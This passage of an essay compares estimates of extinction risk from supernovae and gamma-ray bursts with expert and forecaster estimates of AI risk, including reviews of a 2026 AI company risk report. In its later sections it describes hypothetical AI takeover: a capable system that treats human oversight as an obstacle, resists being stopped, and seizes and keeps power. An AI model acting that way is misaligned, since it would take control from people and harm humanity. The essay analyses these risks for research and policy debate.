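Piran and Jimenez's estimate for gamma-ray bursts has a similar problem. In their abstract, they call a burst of 100 kJ/m² "lethal" and give a 50% chance that one struck Earth in the last 500 million years, causing one of the major mass extinctions. But they chose that threshold based on their overstated figure for ozone loss. The 50% is the chance that a burst this strong struck Earth, not the chance that it caused a mass extinction. It rises to 90% without their correction for the Milky Way's heavy elements.

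Recent modelling suggests the damage may be smaller still. Christoudias, Kirkby and colleagues (2024), in *Earth's atmosphere protects the biosphere from nearby supernovae*, used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere and climate that tracks how ions form particles and clouds. They raised the ionisation from cosmic rays to 100 times its present level, the estimated peak for a supernova 50 parsecs away. In the model, global stratospheric ozone fell by about 10%. The worst seasonal loss, near the poles, was about 30%, roughly half that of today's Antarctic ozone hole. Outside the polar regions, the ultraviolet index rose by about 15%. Extra cloud particles had a cooling effect of 2.5 watts per square metre, comparable in size to the warming effect of human activity since the Industrial Revolution.

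Gehrels and colleagues had applied the same hundredfold increase in their simpler model and found an ozone loss of 22%. The newer model gives a lower figure partly because it includes reactions in which the products of cosmic rays help form ozone as well as destroy it. The older and newer models differ more sharply for a gamma-ray burst of 10 kJ/m². The 2005 simulations gave an average ozone loss of 16%, while in the new model the nitrogen oxides returned to normal within weeks and the ozone loss was not substantial.

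Christoudias and colleagues conclude that nearby supernovae are unlikely to have caused mass extinctions. That conclusion is broader than their simulations, which did not include a supernova at 20 parsecs or a gamma-ray burst of 100 kJ/m², the cases that matter most for the Devonian and Ordovician hypotheses. The simulations covered only one year, after a year of adjustment, and left out the direct effects of radiation on living things. They estimate that people at ground level would receive a lifetime dose of about 2 sieverts from cosmic rays. This would be a very high dose if received all at once, but there is little evidence about its effects over a lifetime. Their results are strong evidence against a supernova at 50 parsecs as the cause of a mass extinction, but only weak evidence against one at 20.

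A mass extinction would fall far short of ending all life. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, asked what would kill tardigrades, microscopic animals that tolerate extreme radiation, heat and cold. Life around volcanic vents in the deep ocean does not depend on sunlight, so they looked for events that could boil the seas. Even on pessimistic assumptions, a gamma-ray burst would have to be within about 13.8 parsecs to do so, whereas one about 2,000 parsecs away could seriously damage the ozone layer. According to Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, a supernova would have to be within 0.04 parsecs to boil the seas, much closer than any star except the Sun. They add that biodiversity recovered within about 10 million years of the Ordovician extinction, whatever its cause. Neither the survival of tardigrades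 nor a recovery that takes 10 million years would help humans much.

Sade and colleagues asked the narrower question of when a burst could have ended the line of descent that led to humans. They argue that ozone loss mattered little before about 540 million years ago, because life did not yet depend on a lasting ozone layer. Water then sheltered human ancestors until they moved onto land, between 375 and 350 million years ago. From some time between 300 and 250 million years ago until after the dinosaurs had gone, the mammal-like and mammalian ancestors of humans were mostly active at night or lived in burrows. This leaves two periods of exposure totalling 100 to 200 million years. For the longer estimate, Sade and colleagues expect about 0.35 lethal bursts, or a 30% chance of at least one.

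Sade and colleagues may overstate the protection. Animals that never saw daylight could still have starved if the plants and plankton at the base of their food chain died, and the paper leaves open whether human ancestors would have survived such a collapse. Its argument that water gave shelter is compatible with the Ordovician hypothesis, in which most of the victims lived in the sea, only if the deaths were concentrated near the surface. The 100 to 200 million years also concern the survival of one lineage and do not lower the rate at which bursts strike Earth.

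### The rates per century

The table gives the competing estimates as chances per century, assuming a steady average rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used recurrence times of 100 million years for supernovae and 170 million years for gamma-ray bursts. The gamma-ray burst figure matches the estimate that Melott and colleagues called crude.

| Dangerous explosion | Estimate | Average interval (million years) | Chance per century |
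|---|---|---|---|
| Supernova | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| GRB | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 170 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Long GRB of at least 100 kJ/m², uncorrected for heavy elements | Piran and Jimenez | 220 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Supernova within 20 parsecs | Fields and colleagues | 250 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Supernova within 20 parsecs | Quintana and colleagues | 400 | 1 in 4 million |
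| GRB within 3,000 parsecs, conservative estimate | Melott and colleagues | 500 | 1 in 5 million |
| Supernova within 8 parsecs | Gehrels and colleagues | 670 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| Long GRB of at least 100 kJ/m², corrected | Piran and Jimenez | 720 | 1 in 7.2 million |

Researchers disagree about which explosions are dangerous and how often they occur, but their estimates differ by a factor of only about seven. Adding the highest rate for supernovae to the highest for bursts gives about 1 in 630,000 per century, which is still on the order of 1 in a million. The fossil record suggests a similar upper limit, since even if stellar explosions had caused all five major mass extinctions, the rate would be only about 1 in a million per century. Proving that a burst caused the Ordovician extinction would therefore barely raise estimates of the danger. Ord's estimate of 1 in a billion is lower because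 it also accounts for the chance that humans would survive.

### What could settle the question

A nearby supernova would scatter radioactive atoms over Earth. Researchers have found iron-60, an isotope that supernovae produce, in deep-sea deposits, lunar soil and Antarctic snow. They attribute it to at least one supernova 2 to 3 million years ago, some 50 to 100 parsecs away. But iron-60 has a half-life of only 2.6 million years, so none from a Devonian supernova would remain.

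Plutonium-244, with a half-life of 80 million years, is a better candidate. About 4% of any that arrived in the late Devonian would still exist, and about 2% of any from the Late Ordovician. Earth has almost no natural background of it, and living animals absorb it into their bones. Fields and colleagues estimate that a supernova 20 parsecs away in the late Devonian would have left up to 30,000 surviving atoms per square centimetre. They say that even a few atoms in fossils of the right age would be unambiguous evidence if they did not come from human activity. Samarium-146 lasts slightly longer, but it dissolves in seawater and could be too diluted to detect. Uranium-235 lasts much longer, but Earth's own supply would hide it.

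A failure to find plutonium-244 would be less informative. Fields and colleagues assume that ordinary supernovae are its main source, but astronomers are unsure of this, and mergers of neutron stars may produce much of it. Finding plutonium-244 would show that debris from an explosion reached Earth around the time of the extinction, but not that the explosion caused the extinction. The supernova of 2 to 3 million years ago left debris without causing a major mass extinction. *Near-Earth Supernova Explosions* (2019) notes that nobody has yet found a distinctive geological signature of a supernova as close as 10 parsecs.

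Gamma-ray bursts are harder to trace. According to Melott and Thomas, a burst creates no known isotope that would last much beyond a million years, unless perhaps a strong blast of cosmic rays came with it. The extra nitrates would dissolve and wash away. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* suggests that the Moon's soil may eventually show whether a burst hit Earth in the Ordovician. Until then, the main test is whether fossils from the ancient northern hemisphere show the lighter losses that Melott and Thomas predict.

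A project called SUPREME may provide new measurements for supernovae. It aims to reconstruct the history of nearby stellar explosions over the past 500 million years, which include both the Devonian and the Ordovician extinctions. The physicist Anton Wallner, whose team measured plutonium-244 in deep-sea samples from the last 25 million years, received funding for the project in 2026.

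## Whether low natural risk shows that AI risk dominates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates much higher risks from hazards that people create than from natural hazards. Aird's (2020) database of published existential risk estimates lists all of his figures. The last column below shows each figure divided by Ord's total for natural risk, 1 in 10,000.

| Cause | Chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | Multiple of the natural total |
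|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 330 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | about 330 |
| Other anthropogenic risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| All risks, natural and anthropogenic | 1 in 6 | about 1,700 |

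Ord warns readers not to treat these numbers as completely objective or precise. He explained to Wiblin and colleagues that his AI estimate is the product of two judgements. He sees about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. The 50% is in line with typical survey answers from AI experts and the public. For the 20%, he points out that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find this extremely difficult.

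### Comparing AI with stars and with all natural hazards

Ord's AI estimate is 100 million times his estimate for stellar explosions, but only 1,000 times his estimate for all natural risks. The ratios differ because supervolcanoes make up nearly all of the natural total. The smaller ratio is more informative, since almost any risk is far larger than the risk from stellar explosions. On Ord's figures, even climate change is a million times as likely as a stellar explosion to cause an existential catastrophe.

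An error in the stellar estimate would hardly affect the comparison. If the estimate were 100,000 times too low, the true risk would be 1 in 10,000, the natural total would double to 1 in 5,000, and the AI estimate would still be 500 times that total. The actual error must be far smaller. Even if dangerous explosions were as frequent as the highest published rates imply, about 1 in 630,000 per century, and every one destroyed humanity's potential, the natural total would rise by less than 2%.

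The supervolcano estimate matters much more. Pamlin and Armstrong, whose 2015 figures Aird also lists, put the chance that a supervolcano permanently ends civilisation or kills everyone at 0.00003% over 100 years, about 300 times lower than Ord's figure. Adding their figure for asteroids gives a natural total of about 1 in 600,000, which would make Ord's AI estimate about 60,000 times larger.

### What a record of survival leaves open

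Humanity's long survival is evidence that natural risk is small, but not that AI risk is large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bound on natural risk gives no guarantee about dangers that earlier humans did not face. The fossil record and star counts would be the same even if advanced AI were perfectly safe, so they can't show that AI risk is large.

Because natural risk is low, AI risk doesn't have to be high to exceed it. On Ord's figures, AI is the greater danger if its risk is above about 1 in 10,000 per century. Given his 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI is developed, the chance of then losing control of it would only need to exceed 1 in 5,000. But evidence that AI risk is that high has to come from studying AI. The natural baseline also doesn't help compare AI with other anthropogenic risks. To be the largest risk on Ord's list, AI would have to exceed 1 in 30.

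Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that anthropogenic extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. Their main example is nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest annual bound on natural risk.

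The result depends on the assumed one-in-a-thousand chance. The climate scientist Luke Oman put the chance of extinction after a severe nuclear winter at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. With his numbers, the 1962 risk falls below the strict bound but stays above the tightest of the modest bounds. A single year of crisis is also a poor guide to an average century. As the example shows, an argument about a new danger needs estimates of both the chance of the event and the chance that nobody recovers from it, and neither estimate can come from the survival record.

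Ord expects new dangers to be worse than natural ones because people may aim at destruction. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host often hinders that, whereas the maker of a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible. A similar argument applies to AI that pursues its own goals. In the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle and changes the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival. Such a system might counter attempts to stop it, which an asteroid cannot do. This suggests that the natural record is a poor guide to AI risk, but it does not show how large that risk is.

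### Measured frequencies and personal judgements

There is a serious case against dividing Ord's 1 in 10 for AI risk by his 1 in 10,000 for natural risk, because the two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. Geologists can date past eruptions and astronomers can count supernovae, but nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the 1 in 10 only expresses how strongly Ord expects one. People without data may also choose round numbers such as 1% or 10%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said he had made up his figure of about 10% for how much a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. The ratio of 1,000 between Ord's estimates could therefore reflect a lack of data about AI more than any real difference in danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise says that the data on natural threats are more robust and that anthropogenic threats are far more uncertain, and he thinks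 it reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's figures.

Ord's natural figures also depend on his judgement of whether people would survive a stellar explosion and whether civilisation would recover from a supervolcanic eruption, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.

Anyone who ranks AI below natural hazards is also making a judgement, since a probability under 1 in 10,000 is a very confident claim about a technology that nobody has yet built. But a higher figure needs some positive reason to take AI more seriously than the countless other unprecedented disasters people can imagine, most of which deserve no attention. If there is such a reason, we can be fairly confident that AI is the greater risk, even though the ratio of 1,000 is uncertain.

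### How far the estimates could be wrong

Ord's factor-of-3 margin of error would put AI risk between roughly 3% and 30%, a narrow range for an event without precedent. Aird lists AI estimates ranging from 0.05% (James Fodor, a critic of Ord) to 50% (Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher). Pamlin and Armstrong give a range of 0 to 10%, which leaves open whether AI poses any existential risk. The estimates do not all cover the same outcome and period. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

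A wider margin of error does not by itself reverse the comparison. The two risks would be equal if Ord's AI estimate were 1,000 times too high, or if it were about 30 times too high and his estimate of total natural risk were about 30 times too low. The survival record makes such a large underestimate of natural extinction risk unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about unrecoverable collapse.

Fodor argued in 2020 that Ord's AI estimate was about 200 times too high. He multiplied the chances of four steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

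- AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything arrives within a century (50%)
- it gains the power to dominate humanity (10%)
- it has a reason to do so (10%)
- it causes extinction or keeps permanent control (10%)

The product is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. He defended the low figures by arguing that power depends on loyalty and large-scale cooperation as well as intelligence, that AI need not single-mindedly maximise anything, and that an AI's goals could change after it took over. He said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

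Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with much higher estimates. He argued that an AI could deal with people through a screen, and that one that had already subjugated humanity would be unlikely to change its mind. His figures for Fodor's four steps gave a combined probability of about 1%. He thought it more plausible that many AI systems would take power together, and put the probability of that at about 8%.

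Even Fodor's figure is five times Ord's natural total, but it depends heavily on his three 10% guesses. Halving each guess would cut his estimate to 1 in 16,000, below the natural total, while doubling each would raise it to 1 in 250. Progress in AI since 2020 mainly affects the first step, and certainty about that step would only double his estimate. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether very capable AI would seek power, gain it and keep it.

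A sceptic can put a major anthropogenic risk below the natural baseline, as Fodor does for engineered pandemics. He estimates a 0.0002% chance, or 1 in 500,000, that one causes extinction over a century. That is one-fiftieth of Ord's total for natural risks, although Ord's figure also covers unrecoverable collapse.

### What forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent months making and debating forecasts about global catastrophes. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported the results for AI, counting a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

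The table shows these forecasts beside Ord's and Fodor's estimates. The tournament's figures for natural risk are the superforecasters' medians and exclude disease. Fodor did not estimate natural risk, so his row uses Ord's figure.

| Who estimated the AI risk | Outcome and period | AI risk | Natural risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
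| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.0043% | about 700 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.0043% | about 90 |
| Top-scoring fifth of superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.0043% | about 20 |
| Fodor | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.01% | 5 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.25 |

All the long-range estimates put AI above natural hazards, by margins that vary 200-fold. (Hadshar lists Fodor's figure as 0.0005%, apparently a misprint for 0.05%. The misprinted number would put AI well below Ord's natural total.)

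However, superforecasters thought extinction by 2030 was only a quarter as likely from AI as from natural causes. They were evidently willing to give AI a tiny probability when they thought it deserved one, which weakens the suspicion that people without data pick round numbers. AI dominated their longer-range forecasts entirely because of the risk they assigned to later decades, for which nobody has much of a track record.

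*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that months of debate did little to bring the participants' views together, and that they disagreed most about AI. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates. They may be better forecasters, or they may belong to a small community whose members know one another's opinions.

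Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. They put the probability at 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 0.05% for natural hazards.

The forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts predate the recent advances in AI. A follow-up survey asked how their forecasts would change if AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy as profoundly, arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 38% and 51% gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something equally bad, depending on the question's wording.

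### Evidence from recent AI systems

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord said that none of his main estimates had moved far since *The Precipice*. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst projected path, and that nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He saw large changes for AI but no clear overall direction.

One change was the move from game-playing programs, which learn to defeat opponents, to language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. Language models are not inherently agents with goals, and their training text contains a great deal about human values, so the problem had become how to make them care about those values. Ord also expected people to build agents out of language models. Developers have since done so, which makes it less reassuring that the models are not inherently agents. He was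 concerned that a race between the world's largest companies could push developers into riskier releases. He saw it as a positive change that governments had begun to respond, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023.

Tests of actual AI systems provide more direct evidence. *Risk Report* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

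Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

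In November, METR examined the risk from AI that automates AI research, with much greater access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger.

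These reviews are little help in estimating the risk over a century, because they cover one company's models at one time and later models will be more capable. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, it may not stay low. Anthropic's own list of its assessment's limitations includes sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour as models grow.

The word "low" is also too vague for the comparison with natural risk. A century contains 200 six-month periods. If AI risk were the same in each, a total risk of 10% over the century would mean about 1 in 1,900 per period, and a total of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1 in 2 million. An evaluator could reasonably call either per-period figure low, and no current test can distinguish between them. The reviews can identify the reasons why a particular model is safe and show whether those reasons still hold for the next one.

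### Natural risk as a limit for AI

The total natural risk could also serve as a safety standard, under which AI would be acceptable once its risk fell below 1 in 10,000 per century. This limit has some appeal over the long term. If total risk stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving another ten centuries, compared with 99.9% at 1 in 10,000.

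But the natural rate of extinction is not automatically an acceptable level of AI risk. Nobody chose the risk from supervolcanoes, while companies and governments decide whether to build more powerful AI. An AI risk equal to the total natural risk would double the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that even natural risks may be worth reducing, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The tolerable level of AI risk depends on what people gain from the technology, who bears the danger and how much it would cost developers to reduce it, none of which depends on how often volcanoes erupt or stars explode.
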